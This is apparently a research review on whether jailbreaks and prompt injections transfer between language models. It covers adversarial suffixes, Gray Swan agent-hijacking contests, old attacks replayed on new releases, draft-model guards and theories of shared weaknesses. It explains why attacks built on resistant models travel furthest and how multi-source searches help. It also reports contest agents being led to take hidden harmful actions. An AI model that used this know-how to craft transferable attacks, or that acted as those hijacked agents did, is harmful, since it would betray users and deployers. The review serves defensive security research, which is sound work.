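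One such choice is which models to include. Six of Meade's 13 models had gone through preference optimization, and these six account for most of the failures, so an average over open chat models depends heavily on how many of each kind a study includes. The word "transferable" in the 2023 title is accurate if it means that suffixes sometimes work on other models, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that they usually do.

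Studies also differ in whether they report the result for the best suffix or the average across suffixes. Zou and colleagues reported the better of two Vicuna suffixes for closed models and the best of three for open models. Meade and colleagues averaged over three. On Llama 2 13B, Meade and colleagues' three suffixes succeeded on 0, 0 and 3 of 25 requests, so the average is 4% and the best is 12%.

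The gap can be large because suffixes vary widely in strength. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined 1,200 suffixes built on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request. Most worked on at least 2% of a set of 741 requests, but some were far more effective than others. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) compared suffixes from 100 random starting points per request. Transfer depended on the suffix, the request and the target model, so a study with two or three suffixes per source can easily get an unrepresentative result.

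The average is more useful for judging whether an attack method is reliable, but a company with a public chatbot should care more about the best string, because attackers will share the one that works and discard the rest. However, an attacker can only learn which string is best for a closed model by trying several on it. Best-of-several results therefore involve a small search against the target and are not purely zero-shot.

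The studies also judge answers differently. Zou and colleagues define success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and say that this may need human judgement. According to Meade and colleagues, the 2023 work used an automatic check that counts any reply without common refusal phrases as a success. Such a check can pass an irrelevant or confused reply, which a suffix full of odd text is quite likely to produce. Meade's team used the phrase check for their successful reproduction on GPT-3.5, but for their main results they used Llama Guard, a language model that classifies replies as harmful or harmless. Llama Guard does not test whether a harmful reply is relevant to the request or would help the person who made it.

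The studies also used different test requests. The 2023 set is repetitive, and 25 of its requests contain the word "bomb". Meade and colleagues used a more varied set of 50. In their main transfer tests, however, they built and tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests, whereas the 2023 team tested on new ones. Reusing the requests should have favoured the attack, so it can't explain the lower rates in the later study.

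With closed models, the target may include more than the language model. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website, unlike its programming interface, seemed to have a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model. An attack can therefore fail because the model refuses the request, or because a filter blocks a suffix that would have worked on the model. The difference doesn't matter for judging whether the product is safe, but it matters a great deal for explaining transfer, because a block by the filter isn't evidence about whether two models share a weakness.

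Closed models also change over time. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing and expected their printed examples to stop working. Meade's team saw little transfer to GPT-4 the following year, but the cause could have been a patch, a new model version, weaker suffixes or their different set of requests. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell these causes apart without access to the original version.

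### Newer language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the choice of source model still matters a great deal, and that transfer can work better in one direction than the other. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes built on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 was the more safety-trained of the two models. The result makes sense if a suffix has to be stronger to break a resistant model, and can then break a weaker one more easily. Similarity between two models therefore cannot predict transfer by itself, because it is the same in both directions.

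*Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence against suffix attacks, compares sources more broadly. It tested suffixes built on three open models against a range of other models, including closed ones, and those built on Llama 3 8B transferred best.

The same work tested transfer between undefended models and defended versions of them, which differ only by a small set of newly trained weights. Suffixes that worked well on three families of undefended models never worked on the defended versions, and suffixes built for the defended versions almost never worked on the undefended ones. The search that produced the suffixes for the undefended models did not account for the defence, so the result doesn't show how well the defended models would resist a new search.

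The clearest recent figures for leading closed models come from Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr's *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. The attacker wants the agent to take an action, such as sending a message or moving money, rather than answer a forbidden question. They adapted the 2023 search for this purpose and tested it on 80 cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal.

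An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action in a simulated office, bank, travel or messaging system. The software checked this directly, which avoids most of the problems with judges in the earlier studies.

Strings built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time on other models in the same family. The success rate was 7.7% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hofer and colleagues conclude that attacks built on small open models do not transfer to GPT-5, and that an attacker gains a lot from being able to query the target directly.

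Part of the drop is probably because GPT-5 is hard to attack by any method. A second method, in which a language model writes injections in ordinary sentences and revises them after each failure, succeeded only about 5% of the time when run directly on GPT-5. On Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, that method succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the search descended from the 2023 attack. Hofer and colleagues attribute the search's lower success rate to unstable results under a realistic computing budget.

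These results show that suffixes built on small open models transferred poorly to leading closed models in 2025, but they don't settle whether a stronger attempt would succeed. The source models had about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models. A well-funded attacker might search across several large open models and then choose among many candidate suffixes. This might work better, because in 2023 building suffixes for several models at once and making repeated attempts both raised success on some targets. However, the failures with images are a reason to doubt that adding source models would be enough.

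### A suffix that works across tasks on one system

A universal suffix can be a serious problem even if it never works on a second model. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that makes decisions instead of writing text. A developer gives Jev a question with fixed answers, such as whether a news story is about sport, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. Developers use such models to sort documents, route requests and check whether an AI agent's actions are safe.

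The team had no access to Jev's weights and used only the probabilities it returned. Standard prompt injections, which tell the model what to answer, changed no correct decisions in 10,240 tests. The team then used ten documents from each of nine datasets to search for one suffix per dataset. The suffixes could not mention the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same. On documents not used in the search, the suffixes reversed 114 of 264 correct decisions, or 43%, with a 95% interval of 37% to 49%. A neutral note in the same position reversed none.

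Liu and colleagues also report transfer, but between tasks on the same system, Jev. They tried the suffix for each dataset on the other eight, where Jev had a different question to answer. Across the 72 combinations, the suffixes reversed an average of 18% of decisions. One suffix reversed between 90% and 100% of decisions on five other datasets.

If many applications rely on the same model and differ only in the question they ask, an attacker can develop a suffix on one application and use it on another without querying the second beforehand. To the two companies, this will look like an exploit spreading between separate products. Switching one product to a different model might stop the exploit, but the tests on Jev provide no evidence either way.

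Liu and colleagues name two other studies of Jev, by Lan and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, that do test transfer across models. Those studies mostly reword each document individually, so even a high transfer rate would not show that a single universal suffix transfers from one decision model to another.

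## Do attacks on one deployed language model work on the next release or a rival's model?

Attacks written in ordinary language often work on rival models, especially when they move from a more resistant model to a less resistant one. In a test published in 2026, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model tested, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable, never worked on Opus 4.5. There is less evidence about successive releases. Some new models resist old attacks much better than their predecessors did, while others barely improve. An added filter or training on the old attacks can explain part of an improvement.

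### A contest with 1.8 million attacks

Most of the evidence comes from public contests hosted by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, and the organisers hid the models' names. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent simulated tools and a set of rules, such as never opening another patient's records.

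Participants could attack an agent in conversation or use prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent would read. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly in every kind of task. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks in conversation.

The team then built a test set of 4,700 successful attacks by applying a stricter automated judge and keeping up to five attacks for each pair of model and scenario. To measure transfer, they replayed attacks from each source model on the others. Many attacks spanned several turns. For these, the team removed the source model's final replies and tool results and let the target continue the conversation from that point.

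The target therefore had to continue a conversation whose earlier answers came from another model. If the source had already begun to comply in those answers, the target may have been easier to break than in a new conversation. But the replay also kept the attacker from adapting to the target's answers, which would lower the success rate.

Attacks found on more resistant models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, transferred best. Attacks from almost any source worked on less resistant models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Models from the same developer also tended to fail on the same attacks. Two of the pairs the team names are earlier and later models from one developer (Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5), which is also evidence that attacks still work on later releases.

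The replayed attacks also worked well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, so nobody had selected the attacks for success against them. Across all the models in the replay, one attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models.

Some attacks were universal as well as transferable. One was a template into which the attacker inserted the forbidden request. It worked in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on each of Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R.

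### Replaying attacks on 15 models

A later contest covered only prompt injection and measured transfer rates. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

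The contest made attacks easier than usual because participants saw the whole conversation preceding their injection and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

The transfer test used up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model and a scenario, 2,679 in all. It ran each attack once on each of the 13 contest models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without its reasoning mode. Three of the contest models and this version of Kimi K2 cannot read images, so the test used slightly fewer attacks on them.

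| Model on which the attacks were found | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Above 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Across attacks from all sources, Qwen3 VL 235B failed on 53%, Amazon's Nova 1 Premier on 51%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45% and Opus 4.5 on 2.5%.

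Every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model, so these rates are much higher than the contest rates and don't measure how often a newly written attack would transfer. Participants could also adapt an idea that worked on one model for use on another, so an attack credited to one source may draw on several. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the transfer rates.

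The set also includes each contest model's own attacks, which affects the strongest models' results most. Opus 4.5 failed on about 67 of the 2,679 attacks. If at least half of the 44 attacks that had already broken it worked again, they account for at least 22 of those failures, and its failure rate on attacks found on other models was at most about 1.7%.

Attacks often failed when the team repeated them on the model they came from. This affects how to read the transfer rates, because an attack that works only half the time on its source model can't be expected to work every time on another. Some attacks found on Opus 4.5 may work more reliably on rival models than on Opus 4.5 itself.

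### Why attacks on the hardest model travelled furthest

As with the suffixes built on Llama 3.2, attacks developed against the harder target transferred better. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these attacks exploit a basic weakness in instruction-following that other models share, while attacks on easily broken models can rely on simpler tricks.

Attacks from Opus 4.5 may also transfer well because of the scenarios they came from. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the contest. If all models are weakest in these scenarios, attacks from Opus 4.5 would transfer well even if they were no stronger than other attacks. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenario would help separate the two explanations. The sample is also small, at 44 attacks, so each transfer rate has a standard error of about 6 to 8 percentage points.

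Whichever explanation is right, a developer that learns an attack has broken a highly resistant rival has good reason to test its own model. An attack that has broken only weak models is less of a concern. Dziemian and colleagues drew the same distinction when deciding what to publish. They released 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model and kept most of the others private.

A few broadly effective attacks can also account for many failures. One participant's group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This is weaker evidence that the weakness is easy to find than if many participants had found the same template independently.

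### More capable models are not reliably harder to attack

General ability was not strongly linked to resistance to attacks in either contest. When attacks from the first contest were replayed on o3-mini and o4-mini, their success rates differed considerably, even though the two models have similar abilities. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but its resistance did not improve to match. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports little or no correlation between a model's release date and its resistance.

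In the later contest, the correlation between attack success and scores on a graduate-level science test was −0.31. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.3), but the result does not rule out a moderate link. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

The pattern was clearer among models from one developer. Attacks worked 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on the smallest, Haiku 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its ability.

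### Old attacks on new releases

To find out whether a new release fixes old weaknesses, researchers need to run the same attacks on both versions. In an early comparison of versions, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) found that GPT-4 was less willing to answer sensitive questions in June 2023 than in March. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones also fell, from 84% to 51%. Updates can change many behaviours at once, so an old attack may stop working without anyone having fixed the weakness it used.

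Some apparent changes are noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews this work and notes that Chen and colleagues also asked the same version the same questions twice, and the answers disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The review also reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider may have changed the model behind that name.

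In the transfer test by Dziemian and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of the attacks and Gemini 3 Pro on 16%. The comparison favours the newer model because the set includes attacks chosen for having broken the older one, but this selection doesn't explain most of the gap. With at most nine attacks per scenario, no more than 369 can have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked on it again, it would still have failed on about 36% of the rest. Leaving out the same attacks could raise Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 19% at most.

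A new filter probably doesn't explain it either, because Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them apply by default. In most commercial products, a filter and a model update can arrive together, and readers can't tell from a lower success rate which one helped. VentureBeat reported a 31% hijacking rate for Anthropic's browser agent before its safeguards engaged. When a developer publishes rates both with and without safeguards, readers can see how much of the protection comes from the model, which matters to anyone who uses the same model in another product without the filter.

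Old attacks may also fail on a new model because its developer trained it on them. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their models so that they can improve the models. A model trained on those attacks may resist them without resisting new ones of the same kind, so a low success rate on replay would be weak evidence of a general improvement.

### What developers report

Developers describe the tests they ran on a new model in documents called system cards, but the tests differ too much to compare their results. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on known prompt injections through one kind of tool and reported a single score. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on attacks from the first Gray Swan contest, with an automated attacker, and with its own browser test. Google published no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3.

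*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results for several models on one benchmark, with up to 15 attempts per attacker. Attackers succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the new release brought almost no improvement. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Among Anthropic's models, the success rate was 5.9% for Sonnet 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

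OpenAI's own tests ranked the three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect prompt injections succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The ranking depends on the attacks and on how testers count attempts, even among one developer's models with the same version number.

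The number of attempts also makes older results hard to compare with newer ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The reported 63% suggests that some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly. The difference between 33.6% for Opus 4.5 and 2.0% for Opus 5 can't be credited entirely to the new model, because the attacks may differ as well as the number of attempts.

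Gray Swan has continued the prompt-injection contest with several more rounds in 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The organisers planned new scenarios and new models for each round. This keeps the test current, but success rates from different rounds can't show whether a model family has improved unless someone also replays a fixed set of attacks.

Replaying old attacks on a new model also can't show how well it would resist a new search for attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in an internal copy of the prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human attackers.

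### What a new training run changes

A developer can make a new release by repeating only the post-training on an existing base model or by pre-training a new base model. Outsiders often don't know which happened, and several other things usually change too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated these changes by training 150 small models under controlled conditions.

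The researchers used 25 collections of pre-training data. For each collection, they took three base models from separate pre-training runs and gave each one the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They then sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 answers to each. A prompt counted as reliable against a model if at least 90% of the model's answers to it were not refusals.

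When two models shared a base model, a jailbreak prompt that worked reliably against one also worked reliably against the other 75.0% of the time. The figure fell to 60.9% when the models came from separate pre-training runs on the same data, and to 58.7% when the data differed too. Repeating the pre-training therefore changed which jailbreaks worked much more than changing the data did.

However, new pre-training gave little protection against the strongest attacks. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. The prompts worked about 93% as often on a model from a separate pre-training run with the same data as they did on the original, and about 92% as often on a model pre-trained on different data.

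The single best attack was less stable. The template that worked best on one model was also best on a second model in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. An attacker who knows only which template worked best on the last release may therefore need to try several on the next one, and a developer who tests only that template could miss the one that now works best.

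The automated judge missed many refusals, so the absolute success rates are too high. It put the average at 52.8%, but an audit of its labels lowered this to 27.8%. Human labels on four of the models still showed that models with a shared base agreed more closely. The largest models had only 1 billion parameters, and all the models in the main experiment had broadly the same safety training. The results therefore can't show how much an improved safety recipe would change, or whether the same percentages hold for leading commercial models.

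### Patches built from a few examples

Developers can respond to a newly discovered jailbreak without waiting for a new model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied defences that a developer could build quickly from a few examples. Their approach includes "jailbreak proliferation", which means generating more attacks similar to those observed. The extra examples help a defence recognise variants that nobody has used yet.

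The team reports that fine-tuning a guard, a separate model that screens for jailbreaks, substantially reduced the success rate of attacks similar to the training examples and also of less similar ones. The guard refused only modestly more harmless requests. A patch can therefore cover more than the exact wording that prompted it. But the underlying model keeps the weakness, so the old attack could still work wherever the model runs without the guard.

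A quick patch also has to be updated as attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studies how to detect jailbreaks as the prompts in use change. Part of its data comes from a simulation based on votes on Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared jailbreak prompts. Simulated users picked prompts partly by popularity, and different prompts dominated at different times. The simulation is only a rough guide to what real attackers did, but it shows why a guard trained on one month's popular attacks might face a different mix the next month.

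In tests, attackers who adapt to a defence have often broken defences that had stopped every previous attack, as Dziemian and colleagues note in discussing work by Nasr and colleagues (2025).

### Using small models to catch attacks on large ones

Transfer can also help defenders. If a jailbreak for a large model tends to work on small ones too, defenders can test a suspicious prompt on a small model, which takes little compute. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built a defence on this idea in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*.

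When a prompt arrives, a small draft model writes 20 answers to it. A guard model, Llama Guard 2, reads each answer with the prompt and labels the answer safe or unsafe. If it labels more than 15% of the answers unsafe (at least four of the 20), the system refuses the request without sending it to the large model. Otherwise the large model answers as usual. The user never sees the drafts.

This is a compromise between two common kinds of guard. One reads only the prompt, which is fast but can miss a disguised request. The other waits for the large model's answer, which gives it more information, but the system must then generate a full answer even to a prompt it will block.

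Cai and colleagues first measured how often attacks on large models also worked on small ones. They used three automated methods to produce 30,000 prompts against three large models, then tried them on six small models of 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Prompts from the 2023 suffix search transferred up to 88% of the time. Those from AutoDAN, which evolves more readable text, transferred at most 53% of the time and usually less than 20%. Even a low rate can be useful for detection, because harmless prompts almost never led the small models to produce unsafe answers.

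The defence, using the 125-million-parameter OPT-125M as its draft model, reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 applied to the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for the suffix search but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, so the evidence is much weaker for attacks that read like ordinary language. Llama Guard 2 alone had caught 71.6% of the AutoDAN prompts aimed at Llama 3 70B.

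The draft-model defence reduced missed attacks by an average of 17.4% compared with a guard that read the large model's full answer, but the benefit varied widely across tests, with a standard deviation of 44.7 percentage points. The time saving was clearer, as the defence blocked attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for a full answer took more than five minutes in the slowest case.

The defence accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same as Llama Guard 2 reading the prompt alone. In a separate analysis of the settings, Cai and colleagues say that accuracy reaches 95% when the threshold for blocking is 20%. A higher threshold should cause fewer false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate may be above 2%. The harmless prompts were also ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks, so the result doesn't show how the system would treat legitimate questions about sensitive subjects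 such as poisons or computer security.

It is also unclear how much the defence relies on transfer. OPT-125M was not trained to refuse harmful requests, so it might give an unsafe answer whether or not the prompt contains a jailbreak. Testing the same requests without the attacks would show whether the defence detects shared weaknesses or only harmful requests. A defence that detects only harmful requests could still work, but it might miss an attack that disguises the request in a way only a larger model can interpret.

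Cai and colleagues discuss attacks that fool the large model without triggering the draft model, but they did not test any. They argue that such attacks would be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens, which complicates an automated search across both. This argument doesn't apply to attackers who reword a prompt in ordinary language and see which versions get through.

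## Why do separately trained systems share weaknesses?

Separately trained systems seem to share weaknesses largely because similar data and training goals lead them to rely on similar patterns. Researchers have tested this in image classifiers and language models by changing how a model is trained or where an attack enters it. For Go engines, one experiment has ruled out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the cyclic flaw, but the other explanations remain largely untested.

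### A linear example

Suppose two systems each score an input by multiplying its features by a set of weights and adding the results, and each answers correctly whenever the score is above zero. The weights form a vector that points in the direction that raises the score fastest. Let both vectors have length 1, with an angle θ between them, and let the input score 1 on both systems, so each has a margin of 1.

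If an attacker knows only the source and shifts the input by 2 directly against the source's vector, the source's score falls from 1 to −1 and the source fails. The target's score falls by 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so the target fails only if cos θ is above 0.5, which means θ is below 60 degrees. The attack transfers at 45 degrees, where the target's score falls by 1.41, but not at 75 degrees, where it falls by 0.52.

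A stronger attack works on targets that differ more from the source. A shift of 1.1 breaks the source, but it breaks the target only at angles below about 25 degrees. A shift of 4 breaks the target at angles up to about 75 degrees. This may partly explain why attacks that broke resistant language models transferred better than attacks that broke weak ones.

Two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that in H dimensions the average size of cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, is about √(2/(πH)). With 4,096 dimensions, that is roughly 0.012, and an attack would typically change the target's score by only 0.025. If each system's weaknesses pointed in a random direction, attacks would essentially never transfer. Frequent transfer therefore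 means that something in training has aligned the weaknesses.

An attacker can also build the attack on several sources. Suppose there are k sources and one target, and every pair of vectors has the same cosine, c. If the attacker shifts the input by 2 against the average direction of the sources, the target's score falls by

2c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c).

Building an attack on several sources helps because averaging their vectors preserves the part they share and shrinks the parts that differ. With c = 0.4, an attack built on one source lowers the target's score by 0.80. Using two sources lowers it by 0.96, and using three lowers it by 1.03, which is just enough to break the target.

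Adding sources cannot make up for systems having too little in common. With c = 0.2, the target's score never falls by more than 0.89, however many sources the attacker uses. An attack built on eight sources lowers each source's score by 1.10 but the target's by only 0.73, so it breaks all eight and still fails on the ninth system. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern with images built on eight vision-language models at once.

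More sources also help little when the systems are already very similar. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, built attacks on one, three, five or seven of them, and saw no apparent gain from the larger groups. Attacks built on one network already worked almost as well on the others, so there was little room for improvement. In the linear example with c = 0.9, going from one source to seven increases the fall in the target's score only from 1.80 to 1.88.

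### What research on image classifiers suggested

Real networks behave roughly linearly when the change to an image is small enough. The gradient, the direction of change that raises a network's score fastest, then takes the place of the weight vector. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* reviews three early explanations of why attacks on one network should affect another.

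Tramèr and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found about 25 directions, all at right angles to one another, in which a small shift to the input would fool a network. A significant fraction of these directions also fooled a second network. The two networks' decision boundaries, the points at which the answer changes, were close together in both harmful and harmless directions. For simple linear and quadratic models, they worked out conditions on the data that guarantee transfer. They also constructed tasks on which attacks do not transfer, which shows that training on the same data is not always enough for models to share weaknesses.

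Demontis et al. (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, tested attacks across a range of linear and non-linear classifiers. They related success to the alignment between the source's and the target's gradients, which corresponds to cos θ in the linear example. They also found that a target with a larger gradient is easier to break, because the same shift changes its score more. In addition, they found that a simpler source tends to produce attacks that transfer better, because a complex one has more peculiarities for the attack to fit.

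These two properties help to explain why transfer can work better in one direction than the other, which alignment alone cannot do.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposes that separately trained networks share weaknesses because they rely on faint patterns in images that people do not notice. Training rewards accuracy, so networks learn to use these patterns to predict the correct label, and networks trained on similar images learn many of the same ones. An attacker can then mislead several networks by changing the patterns, without changing what a person sees.

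To test this, the team altered each image slightly so that a network misclassified it, for example as a cat instead of a dog, and then relabelled the image with that wrong class. The resulting training set looked almost entirely mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the new class. The team also found that the original network's attacks transferred best to the network designs that learned most from such a set.

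The experiment shows that attacks can work through useful features that networks share, but not that all attacks do. Some may exploit an accident of one network's training. These accounts also did not predict that images built to break one vision-language model would almost always fail on another. To explain that, later researchers had to distinguish what a network computes from how it represents its input internally.

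### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

Gupta and colleagues begin with two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently. The first turns an input x into a list of internal numbers φ(x), then uses its final weights w to compute the score w·φ(x). The second applies the same rotation to both φ(x) and w, which leaves the score unchanged.

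Both networks give the same output for every input, so an attack on the input has the same effect on both. But an attack that adds a vector δ directly to the internal numbers changes the first network's score by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation between the two. If δ is the strongest attack of its size on the first network, the ratio of the second effect to the first is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation in thousands of dimensions, this cosine is close to zero.

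This proof assumes that the networks agree on every possible input. Separately trained networks mostly agree on inputs like those in their training data, but many adversarial inputs are quite unlike that data. The proof therefore shows how two networks with different internals can share a weakness to altered inputs, but not why they agree on those inputs. Ilyas and colleagues offer one explanation for images.

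The team tested the distinction on the ten image classifiers described above. Attacks on the images transferred, but equally successful attacks on the networks' internal layers mostly did not. Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred a little, possibly because the networks have had less chance to diverge by that point.

For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are vectors inserted where a model would normally have its representations of words. These vectors need not correspond to any typed text. The team trained soft prompts of 80 vectors on eight models, but they almost never worked on other models with the same internal width. The attacks also varied greatly in strength between runs on the model they were trained on, which the team acknowledges limits its conclusions about language models.

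Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved four checkpoints from each run, which made 13 models including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on another of these models as on their source model. The team also compared the internal vectors that pairs of models produce for the same text. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for pairs of fine-tuned models and below 0.05 for pairs of independently developed ones.

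A second measure, CKA, compares the overall pattern in which two models arrange a set of texts, ignoring any rotation between them. Fine-tuned pairs scored above 0.99, while independent pairs ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99. Two separate models can therefore organise text similarly while using entirely different internal directions. This is the situation in the proof, and it would let text attacks transfer but not soft prompts.

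### Why images failed where text succeeded

In the vision-language models in these experiments, a vision network processes the image and a projector converts the result into vectors for the language model. Developers train the projector separately for each model. Gupta and colleagues compared the vectors the projectors produced and found that no two models had similar ones, but models with the same underlying language model had similar representations again by their final layer.

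An image attack therefore ends up as a set of vectors that only one model's projector would produce. The team tested this by skipping the projector and directly optimising the vectors that the language model receives. These attacks transferred. Text suffixes sometimes transferred too. The team built each suffix on two vision-language models and tried it on 14 others without any image. The success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0% to 100% across targets. Targets with the same language model as the sources tended to be more vulnerable.

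This account fits the transfer failures that Schaeffer and colleagues reported, including their finding that sharing a vision network or a language model did not help transfer. However, it treats an image as if it were an internal attack, even though the attacker changes only the pixels, and pixel changes transfer well between ordinary image classifiers. The explanation depends mainly on the projector, so the results may not extend to models that process images without one.

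*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, apparently a later version of the same work, adds that text enters every model through a shared set of discrete tokens, while images go through each model's own continuous mapping. The tokens are only roughly shared, because developers often divide text differently. But all the models receive the same words, and developers train them on much of the same public text.

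### Similar representations and transferable jailbreaks

If jailbreaks transfer because models organise text in similar ways, they should transfer best between the models that organise it most alike. Angell and colleagues tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

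An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it would help with the original request. The team used the average of the ten scores as the jailbreak's strength on the source and the highest of the ten as its success on the target. A single answer would have been an unreliable measure, because scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from 0 to 1 across the ten answers.

To measure similarity, the team gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they took the model's internal vector at the last token, 80% of the way through its layers, and found the 100 other instructions with the closest vectors. For each pair of models, they divided the number of neighbours the two lists shared by the number that appeared in either list. A score of 0.42 means that about 59 of each instruction's 100 neighbours were the same. Like CKA, the measure ignores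 rotation, so two models that organise text alike can score highly even if soft prompts would not transfer between them.

The team then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on a source model predicted its success on a target model. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Predictions were good for every pair of very similar models, but their quality varied widely for less similar pairs. This relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

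The study used many prompts but only 20 models, so its evidence is limited. The models form 190 distinct pairs, but the pairs overlap because each model appears in 19 of them. Only six models had at least 14 billion parameters, and three of those were 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The team also chose the point 80% of the way through the layers because it predicted transfer best, which would make the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

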